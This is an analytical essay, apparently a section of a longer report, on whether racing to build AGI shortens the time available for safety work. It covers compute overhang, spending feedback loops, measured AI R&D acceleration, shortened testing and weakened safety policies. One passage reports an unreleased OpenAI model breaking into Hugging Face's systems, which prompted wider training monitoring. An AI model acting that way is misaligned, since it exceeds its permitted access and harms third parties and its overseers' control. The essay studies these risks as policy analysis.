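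Suppose developers build the first AGI as soon as their largest computing clusters can train it. To train a successor with ten times as much compute, they must first build far larger clusters. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take almost three years. Epoch AI also expects each tenfold increase to add about a year to the time it takes to bring new compute into use. Safety researchers would have those years to study AGI before anything much more powerful existed.

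If AI research stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, a dollar would buy 16 times as much compute by the end of the pause, on the trend Davidson cited. When research resumed, a developer might build AGI with a small part of the available compute and then scale it up 16-fold almost at once.

Anyone who accepts this argument gives up time before AGI to get more time after it. If hurrying removes 12 months before AGI and adds four after it, it makes sense only if each later month is worth more than three earlier ones. Amodei thinks the difference in value was once that large. In his September essay he compared studying the models of 2023 to "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". But safety researchers told Alexander in 2023 that they already had as much work as they could handle with existing models. By September 2026 Amodei thought current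 models so informative that developers should slow down to study them, and Goertzel reports that Altman quickly endorsed the essay. For people who share that view, hurrying is no longer worth the lost time.

The main objection is that developers went on to build more computing power. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand chip production. Garrison Lovely pointed out that this would increase the overhang Altman had warned about. Lovely didn't expect him to raise the full amount, but even 1% of it would have nearly doubled the world's annual spending on chipmaking equipment. Altman didn't answer the objection when he retorted that people could help to secure "our collective future" or write Substacks about why the effort would fail (Daniel, 2024, *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*).

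A better reply is that chips aren't spare if developers use them as soon as they are made. AI then improves in steps, and researchers can look for problems at each step. On this view, the danger comes from chips that pile up before anyone knows how to use them for AGI. Someone could add that other companies would have built the chips anyway, but this repeats the claim that each developer's effect is negligible, which is questionable when the effects of five developers are added together.

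The reply works for idle chips but not for chips serving customers. A developer that reached AGI could move those chips to training a successor, or use them to run a huge number of copies of the AGI as researchers. The more chips it could move, the larger the possible jump, and extra chip factories would let the supply grow faster afterwards. To reduce the overhang, developers would have to speed up research while holding back the supply of chips. They have pushed to increase both, so a wish to use up spare computing power can't explain or justify what they have done.

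### What would show that a careful leader lowers the risk

A careful company that joins the race would have to show that its caution lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the earlier arrival of AGI raises it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four equally matched developers are racing, and AGI built by any of them would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. If a fifth developer joins with an equal chance of winning and a risk of only 10%, the overall risk falls to 18%. But suppose also that each month of lost safety time adds half a percentage point. If the newcomer brings AGI forward by three months, the risk rises to 19.5%. If its presence also makes rivals hurry, so that AGI arrives six months sooner in total, the risk rises to 21%, which is higher than before it joined.

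The result could reverse if rivals copy the newcomer. Suppose its example cuts each rival's risk from 20% to 18%. The overall risk is then 16.4% before counting the lost time. Adding three points for the six months gives 19.4%, slightly lower than if the company had never existed. The answer depends heavily on how much rivals copy and how many months the field gains, and nobody has measured either.

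Researchers could study copying by comparing practices that Anthropic promoted with similar ones that it didn't. If the promoted practices spread faster under the same regulatory pressure, that would be good evidence for a race to the top. Records of why candidates turned down other companies would also help, since the evidence for the hiring effect is mostly Amodei's own account. Acceleration is harder to measure, but internal documents might show whether rivals brought forward releases or raised budgets in response to Anthropic's models. Carlsmith warns that in a world without Anthropic, its staff would have been doing something else. Some might have worked on safety elsewhere, and others might have sped up a rival.

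The best evidence would come from a decision that required the company to sacrifice a lot. The case for careful leadership would be much stronger if a leader held back a much better model until it could show the model was safe, and rivals then adopted the same standard instead of taking its customers. If the leader carried on after its own tests had given it reason to stop, that would greatly weaken the case. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

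## How much earlier extra money and haste bring AGI

Whether a careful developer does more good than harm depends partly on how many months sooner its money and haste bring AGI. The money pays for chips and researchers, and only some of their work makes the next model better.

### How money becomes progress

A developer can improve a model by training it with more compute or by finding better algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses Anthropic's term "compute multipliers" for better algorithms, since an algorithm that needs half the compute for the same result is as good as twice the compute. In these terms, the effective compute that Davidson's model tracks is

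training compute × compute multipliers.

Money buys training compute directly. To find compute multipliers, a developer needs researchers with ideas and more compute to test those ideas. Cotra assumes for simplicity that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. On that assumption, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute).

Doubling both the number of researchers and the number of chips they use for experiments doubles the pace of research. Doubling only the number of researchers raises it by 41%, because they have to share the same chips.

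As an invented example, suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year, with algorithms and training compute each contributing half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. AGI needs either five or two more tenfold increases, so it is five or two years away. All developers then raise their spending to 10% above their earlier plans and keep it there. The table shows how many months sooner AGI arrives.

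| What the extra money buys | AGI five years away | AGI two years away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% more training compute only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% more researchers only | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 10% more of everything | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 3% more of everything, because prices rise | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Extra training compute brings AGI about two weeks sooner, no matter how far away it is. Faster algorithmic progress adds up over time, so it saves more time when AGI is further away.

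The example leaves out diminishing returns. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, and Cotra notes that each new compute multiplier takes more work than the last. Developers have kept up the pace by continually adding staff and chips. To sustain a faster pace, they would have to increase those inputs faster every year, so the effect of a single 10% rise would fade. It would therefore save less time than the table shows, especially over five years.

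Shortages further reduce the time saved. If every developer bids for the same chips, much of the extra money only raises their price, as in the last row. Chip factories take so long to build that one begun today could do little to speed up AGI that is two years away. Extra money also can't run a data centre before it has electricity. Experienced researchers are scarce too, and hiring them from a rival mostly moves progress from one company to another.

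Haste can bring AGI sooner without extra spending. A developer can move chips from serving customers to research, or start using a new model before it has finished testing it. Suppose AGI is four generations of models away and developers test each generation for two months before using it to build the next. Skipping the tests would save eight months, more than any spending increase in the table would. But developers can save that time only once per generation, and they could lose it if an untested model damaged their work.

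### When AI does part of the research

A developer whose AI systems can do useful research can add labour without hiring anyone, by running more of those systems on extra chips. In the example, 10% more compute would then mean 10% more of every research input. If AGI were otherwise five years away, this would bring it more than three months sooner, compared with two weeks sooner if the developer used the extra chips only for training.

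Better algorithms also make AI systems better at research, which helps them find still better algorithms. This process, called recursive self-improvement, accelerates progress only if the systems' research productivity grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose the next doubling of algorithm quality takes a year and each doubling requires twice as much work as the one before. If each doubling also makes the AI systems twice as productive, the following one takes another year. If it makes them three times as productive, the following two take eight months and just over five months. If it makes them only 1.5 times as productive, the following one takes 16 months, so progress slows even though AI is doing the research.

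Experts disagree about which case is realistic. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a workshop CSET held in July 2025, describes this split. Some observers think full automation of AI research is on the way and could bring rapid acceleration, while others see AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

If extra money makes self-improvement begin three months sooner and everything afterwards takes as long as it would have anyway, AGI arrives only three months sooner, even if progress accelerates. When progress is twice as fast, a fixed head start in training compute saves half as many days. Money has a larger effect during the acceleration only if it buys enough AI labour to outweigh this smaller saving.

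### Estimates of the speed-up so far

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave the assessors unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying its publication could speed up other developers.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

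The assessors' main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when the assessors included models from all developers. They suggested Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic tuned its models less closely to the tests than other companies did.

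The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. He thinks the internal models rule this out. A single jump would move the expected date of AGI forward once, while a lasting faster pace would keep bringing it closer.

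The assessors' guess that AI accounts for about 80% applies only to the current acceleration, because they thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The redactions prevent outsiders from checking the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so it deserves less confidence than the measured change in pace.

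Anthropic had a financial reason to look fast. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But its own public estimate had been lower than METR's. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. A private version of its risk report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

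Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold, which is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the review, thinks Anthropic had crossed it by November.

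Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, converted METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Roughly, if progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI by itself makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. This estimate is based on METR's evidence, so it can't independently confirm METR's findings. The result still surprised the forecasters, whose most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

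A speed-up of this size in overall progress requires a much larger one in research labour. Cotra reasons that if algorithms supply half of all progress and training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must advance three times as fast to double the total. Better algorithms depend on both labour and experiment compute, so tripling their pace with the same experiment compute takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra estimates that labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Because the easier improvements have also been running out faster, Cotra roughly estimates that labour is now ten times as productive.

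Staff at Anthropic reported a similar figure, about 12 times, but people's estimates of their own productivity are unreliable. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic researchers thought in the spring that Mythos made them four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the real gain at about 1.6 times. Todd also cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Participants in a survey that METR (2026) published in May reported a median gain of 3 times in speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work.

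If Greenblatt was right in the spring, labour productivity must have risen roughly sixfold in about half a year to reach Cotra's figure of ten. In Cotra's simple formula, a 1.6-fold gain in labour raises overall progress by only about 13%. Anthropic's unreleased models give some reason to think AI became much more useful over the summer. But Greenblatt's estimate could have been too low, METR's could have been too high, or the formula may exaggerate how much labour a given speed-up requires.

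Tests of AI working alone show much smaller results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the agents hadn't seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's performance gain, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time. This result covers only one invention, but it is consistent with METR's assessors, who also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. An assistant that writes code and runs experiments can still speed up researchers a great deal, even if it can't come up with their best ideas.

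In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although AI was automating some parts of it. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

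METR's and Google's findings both rest partly on an index of what models can do, so both measure results to some extent. But outsiders assessed Anthropic, while Google assessed itself. METR also compared two periods and then judged how much of the change was due to AI, whereas Google asked whether the whole research process had become significantly faster. Anthropic and Google may also have got different amounts of help from AI.

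AI could be contributing a lot even if the index is steady. If ideas are getting harder to find, the pace might have fallen without AI. That could reconcile Google's report with a later remark by the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Alternatively, the situation may have changed since October, or he may have used the term loosely. The article describes AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which could happen whether or not the overall pace increases.

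The evidence makes a substantial speed-up likely at Anthropic, but doesn't yet make one likely across the industry. None of it measures how much progress an extra dollar buys. Google comes closest in its explanation of Argon's score, where it credits investment with an improvement beyond the usual trend.

### Calculating the loop gain

Loop gain, *k*, is how much more developers spend when they expect AGI a year sooner, multiplied by how much sooner AGI arrives per unit of extra spending. Suppose, for illustration, that expecting AGI a year sooner leads developers to spend 10% more, and that 10% more spending brings AGI 0.3 years sooner. Then *k* is 0.3.

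The assumed 0.3 years is slightly more than the best result in the earlier table, so it is generous if chips are scarce or ideas are running out. The 10% is a guess, and it should also include haste, since a developer that expects AGI sooner may cut testing without spending more. *k* is then the sum of the effects of money and haste.

Suppose that AGI would arrive in January 2036 if developers expected it then, but a mistaken forecast leads them to expect it in January 2033. Their expectation is three years too early, so it brings AGI forward by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 years, to early 2035. This reduces the forecast's error, but AGI still arrives about two years later than predicted.

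A real technical advance has a larger effect, because it moves the date directly and then sets off the loop. Suppose that a discovery would by itself bring AGI one year sooner. Developers notice and move their forecasts by a year, and their extra spending brings AGI another 0.3 years closer. They revise their forecasts by 0.3 years, which gains another 0.09, and so on. The total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*),

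or about 1.4 years. The loop has added about five months to the effect of the discovery.

Each round takes time because developers must notice the change, approve new budgets and wait for chips, so they may complete only one or two rounds before AGI arrives. After one round, the discovery has brought AGI 1.3 years closer. The full effect in the formula occurs only if people foresee all the later rounds or have time to complete them.

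The closer *k* is to 1, the more a small change in timing grows. At 0.5, a discovery that would bring AGI one year closer on its own brings it two years closer, and at 0.9 it brings AGI ten years closer, if AGI was that far away. At exactly 1, AGI could arrive in whatever year every developer expected, whether 2035 or 2045. Above 1, AGI would arrive even sooner than an early forecast predicted, so developers would shorten their forecasts again and spend still more, until they ran out of chips, money or ways to go faster. Disappointment would have the opposite effect, as longer forecasts and lower spending reinforced each other.

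In theory, *k* could be above 1. Capital spending by the four largest investors grew by 84% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If budgets kept growing at that rate and developers set them by how many years away they expected AGI to be, expecting it a year sooner would make them spend next year's budget now, or 84% more. In the earlier example, 84% more of everything would bring AGI about 20 months sooner, which gives a *k* of about 1.7. But suppliers couldn't deliver so many extra chips at once, and companies base much of their spending on customer demand. The more developers raise their spending together, the less each extra dollar buys, which also helps keep *k* down.

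The time saved can also change as AGI gets closer. In the table, 10% more of everything saves half as much time when AGI is two years away as when it is five years away. Developers may respond more strongly to a forecast when AGI is near, but their extra money then has less time to take effect.

### Telling the loop apart from technical progress

A moderate loop would be hard to detect. With a *k* of 0.3, the discovery in the example causes 70% of the total change in the date and the loop causes 30%. An observer would see a technical result followed by shorter forecasts, higher spending and faster progress. The rival explanation predicts the same sequence, since successful technology attracts money even if nobody is thinking about AGI. A correlation between forecasts and spending therefore can't show which explanation is right.

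Some recent acceleration clearly had technical causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR found that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration at Anthropic, which also suggests technical causes.

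Money still contributed. Anthropic had to pay for more compute and staff to keep up its historical rate of progress, and it needed chips to run the AI that sped up its researchers. Some of that money may have come from investors who expected AGI soon. Google's account of Argon's score is more direct evidence that investment leads to progress, but it doesn't show why Google invested.

Better evidence would come from forecasts that changed without any new technical result, for example because forecasters found a better method. In August, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model to account for the need to train a new AI model before developers can benefit from better software (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). This made very fast progress less likely in the forecast. If developers regularly adjusted their budgets after such revisions, technical progress would be a poor explanation for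 the adjustments. This particular revision was probably too small to affect anyone's budget, so researchers would need to collect many cases and concentrate on forecasts that company leaders read.

A delay in news can also help show whether rivals were reacting to better products or to a new belief about how close AGI was. Anthropic's acceleration began around October 2025, but METR's estimate became public only in November 2026. If rivals had been reacting to better products, they would have raised their spending during that year. A sudden rise after the publication would suggest that they were reacting to the new belief, though researchers would still have to allow for other news, including Anthropic's plan to sell shares.

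Researchers could also compare companies with similar revenue whose leaders see the same public results but expect AGI at different times. If the loop exists, the companies whose leaders expect AGI sooner should buy more chips than their customers need. But those leaders may expect it sooner because they have seen better unreleased models, so researchers would need internal records of what the leaders knew when they set their budgets.

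The second response, that of progress to spending, needs a different test. Late chip deliveries could provide one, because they reduce a developer's compute for reasons unrelated to its AGI forecast. If the affected developers fall behind by about as much as their lost compute would predict, researchers can estimate how many months of delay a given amount of spending prevents. They would also have to count the gains of any rival that received the chips instead, because those gains could leave the arrival date of AGI unchanged.

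None of the studies of research speed described here carries out these tests. METR, Google and Epoch AI tracked how quickly AI improved, but did not compare budgets with the beliefs of the people who set them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular measurements that would help, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of labour. A rise in that share could show that developers were replacing researchers with AI, but not whether they did so because they expected AGI soon. Potlogea and Ho's calculation of how doubt reduces investment is closer to the first response, though it concerns an imaginary planner.

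Researchers would need dated internal records of forecasts, budgets and chip deliveries from several companies to estimate *k*. If those records showed that budgets rose only after better models or higher revenue, and that developers never cut corners because of a forecast, *k* would be close to zero, no matter how much money can speed up progress.

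## What an earlier date takes from safety work

If AGI arrives a year sooner, safety researchers have one year less to prepare. Haste can also make it harder for them to work carefully in the time that remains, and the two losses compound. Suppose that researchers expected 24 months before AI became dangerous, and a race cuts this to 18, which removes a quarter of their time. If they also get 20% less done each month because their company keeps moving staff and chips to its next model, they complete only 14.4 months' worth of work, 40% less than the 24 months' worth they expected.

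A company can become more careful whenever it wants, for example by delaying a release, but it can't by itself recover the months lost to an earlier AGI date, because its rivals have moved ahead too. University researchers and legislators also lose those months, however carefully the companies behave.

### Work that needs calendar time

Money speeds up some safety work. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the most dangerous capabilities, the company runs automated tests on every frontier model before release. With more chips, it can run more of these tests at once. If the senior staff who review the results want more evidence, they can ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory biology experiments or an assessment by outside specialists. These take longer, and more money doesn't shorten the time that cells need to grow in an experiment.

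Experiments also take time when each depends on the one before. In August 2026 OpenAI put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The company wanted to train and test models on a smaller scale first, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Extra chips could shorten each small run, but researchers would still have to study the results before they could safely start the large one.

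Outside audits lose value when progress speeds up, even if the auditors work as fast as before. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment publicly on its risk reports within 30 days of receiving them, and a report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. A public review can be a month or two out of date when it appears. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, it makes as much progress in two months as it once made in four.

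More frequent audits would reduce the delay, but Anthropic found that they could also become less thorough. Its first safety policy required a full set of tests every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of comprehensive testing. It also disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, though it thought the resulting risk was low. The longer interval allows better tests, but a model can change more between them.

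Lawmaking may be the hardest part of safety work to speed up. Legislators have to agree on a text, hear objections and give companies time to comply, and the public needs time to decide what it wants. Amodei lists more time for public debate as one benefit of slowing down.

### Shorter tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside (JikGuard, *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

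Critics also objected to how OpenAI tested its models. A former technical employee complained that it tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions that developers are still changing. Another concern was fine-tuning, or extra training on a narrow task, which can reveal what a determined criminal might get a model to do. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini said an older model could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such results for newer models.

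OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

This reply is partly right. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published days after the newspaper's report, that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A modest improvement to a model that testers already know needs less testing than a new generation like GPT-4, so comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the loss of care. But automated tests can replace slower ones only if someone checks that they catch the same dangers. Even insiders found it hard to tell what the company was doing. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that "I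 could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

The reports link the shorter tests to competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. They are evidence that racing reduces care, but only indirect evidence that expecting AGI soon does, because they don't show that OpenAI would have tested for longer if it had expected AGI later.

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 was mixed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). In August, the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to secure its research systems after an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

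OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models in training, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. These were real precautions, but OpenAI took them after a serious incident. Until then, its monitoring hadn't covered every training run in which a model could use tools. A company that feared losing a race would have an obvious reason to skip monitoring that takes this much computing power.

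### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework contains a clause that lets the company weaken its safeguards if a rival is careless. It applies when another developer builds or releases a model with highly dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it may then lower its own requirements only if it

- judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
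- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's and shares information to prove it.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, but the argument for it is sensible. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from an unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. The argument is much weaker for a model that might act against its developer's wishes. A rival's uncontrolled model doesn't make OpenAI's own model easier to control, so the condition about overall risk should rule out weaker safeguards in that case.

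Suppose two developers have this clause and safeguards rated 80 out of 100, and a third releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards rated 30. If the first two judged that overall risk would not rise, both could lower their safeguards to 31. They could go no lower, because the clause requires each to stay above the third. The clause therefore can't lead developers to keep undercutting each other, but a single careless developer could lower the standard for the others.

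The wording may change. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own August announcement didn't mention the clause about rivals. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in late September, proposed requiring developers to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would be stricter than testing mainly before release, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to put the proposal into practice.

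Under the 2025 text, the framework's strictest rule requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level for cyberattacks until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level. It kept much of the work on Astra paused and allowed some to continue under its strictest security controls. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this was enough, because the 2025 text didn't define a standard for "Critical" safeguards.

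Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 for a reason similar to the one behind OpenAI's clause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense amid rapid progress "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted by PC Gamer). The table summarises the company's promises in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
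| --- | --- |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes its lead is significant |
| Every rival at or near the same level has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
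| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | No specific promise to delay |

The last row describes the situation in which a race is most dangerous. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its promises don't cover, and in April it made clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best. But that leaves the decision to the company's leaders when they have the most to lose by pausing.

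The promises in the first two rows apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic intends this to mean models that cross its warning threshold for faster progress, or that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost. In July it specified that a steady pace doesn't count as acceleration, even if progress would have slowed without AI. A steady pace does still give safety researchers as much time between models as they had before, but AI could be doing a large share of the research before either promise applied.

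OpenAI can use its clause only after confirming that a rival has been careless. Anthropic gave up its earlier promise before any such case had arisen, because it thought one was likely enough to prepare for. An expectation about rivals was enough to loosen a safety commitment, though Anthropic did not justify the change by giving a date for AGI.

Anthropic says the rewrite separates more honestly what it can achieve alone from what the whole industry would have to do. It still promises to maintain its existing protections against biological weapons whatever its rivals do, and it now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments could be trusted. A weaker promise removes one obstacle to hurrying,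 though it doesn't by itself make any model less safe.

### What racing did to structural biology

AI companies publish too little for a careful comparison of rushed and unrushed work. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, publish much more. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where these scientists deposit their results. Each structure has quality scores based mainly on how well it fits the experimental data. One of these scores, resolution, measures how much detail the data can show, and researchers can't manipulate it. The scores don't depend on how important the protein is.

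Hill and Stein identified races by looking for teams that had worked on the same protein at the same time. They also estimated how promising each protein had looked in advance by predicting how many citations its solved structure would receive, using facts available to any scientist at the start, such as the number of existing papers about it. They expected the most promising proteins to attract the most competitors, and therefore the most rushed work.

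They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th. The promising ones were four percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished their structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure below roughly three-quarters of the others. These gaps are between promising and unpromising proteins, and the difference between contested and uncontested projects could be larger or smaller. Teams work in secret, so they respond to the rivals they expect as well as to those that exist.

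Promising proteins might have poorer structures because they are harder to work on. Hill and Stein adjusted for complexity, which barely changed the results, and then looked at scientists with less reason to race. Structural-genomics groups receive US federal funding to solve a wide variety of proteins for others to use. Only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. If difficulty alone explained the poor quality of promising structures, quality should decline as steeply in these groups as it does among other scientists. Hill and Stein found a steeper decline among the other scientists, and the pressure to publish first probably explains the difference.

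They also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project appeared to be. Those who believed a project was very competitive said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks. This is the part of the study closest to the feedback loop, because it changed the researchers' beliefs without changing the project. But survey answers may differ from behaviour in a laboratory, and the belief was about rivals, not about when the whole field would reach its goal.

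Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming that a typical structure costs $120,000 to redo. It would have been cheaper for the first team to take its time. A developer that made a serious mistake with AGI might not get a second attempt, so the same loss of care could do far more damage. On the other hand, an AI company has a stronger reason than a biologist to check its work, because it could lose its customers or control of its own systems, while a biologist risks little by publishing a poor structure.

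### How much an extra year is worth

More time reduces the risk only if researchers can use it. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that proposals for a pause in 2023 "made little sense" for this reason. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers couldn't use them to study how such behaviour arises or how to prevent it. He thinks an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

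If Amodei is right, it matters when a race speeds up development. Suppose a race moves AGI from 2032 to 2030. If the race had already saved those two years by 2026, developers would have reached this year's models in 2026 instead of 2028, and researchers would still have four years between these models and AGI, the same as without the race. But if developers would have reached this year's models in 2026 anyway, and the race saves the two years afterwards, that period shrinks from six years to four. Researchers then lose a third of the time in which, on Amodei's view, they can learn most.

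But earlier time was still useful for safety work. The safety researchers who told Alexander in 2023 that they were already fully occupied may not have been doing valuable work, but some preparation clearly didn't need stronger models. Engineers could have isolated research systems from the internet and monitored more training runs before any model broke out. Legislators could have started drafting rules. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that, to be ready for AI that could fully automate research, it would need significant progress on safety research and security by the earlier point when AI gave every researcher the equivalent of a skilled engineering assistant.

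The same examples show that extra time can go to waste. OpenAI had more than three years after releasing GPT-4 to extend its monitoring, but did so only after the Hugging Face incident. A pause in 2023 might have produced better safeguards, or it might only have postponed the incident that led to them.

Others think a year or two is far too little time even now. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project don't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland reads him as thinking that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough.

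How much an extra year helps depends partly on how safety research reduces risk. If each discovery makes AI somewhat safer, every month helps, even if solving the whole problem would take a decade. But if only a complete solution works and finding it takes ten years, having four years instead of three may change little. Safety work probably includes both kinds of problem. Monitoring catches more misbehaviour as it improves, whereas a method for aligning superintelligence may have to work the first time.

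### Whether AI can make up the lost time

AI that speeds up capabilities research might speed up safety research too. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. OpenAI expects that its models will soon do most of its security work, including defence against other models, and hopes that its safeguards will then improve as fast as its models do. If safety research sped up as much as capabilities research, an earlier date for AGI would not reduce the amount of safety work done before it arrives.

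AI will struggle to make up for the lost time if some safety work can't be hurried. Suppose that a safety programme would take 24 months without AI's help, and faster progress leaves only 12. If six months of the programme consist of steps that nobody can speed up, such as outside reviews, researchers have six months left for the other 18 months of work, so AI must make that work three times as fast. If 12 months of the programme can't be hurried, those steps use up all the available time, and no finite speed-up of the remaining work would let researchers finish on time. This calculation assumes that the steps happen one after another. Researchers who could overlap them would need less help from AI.

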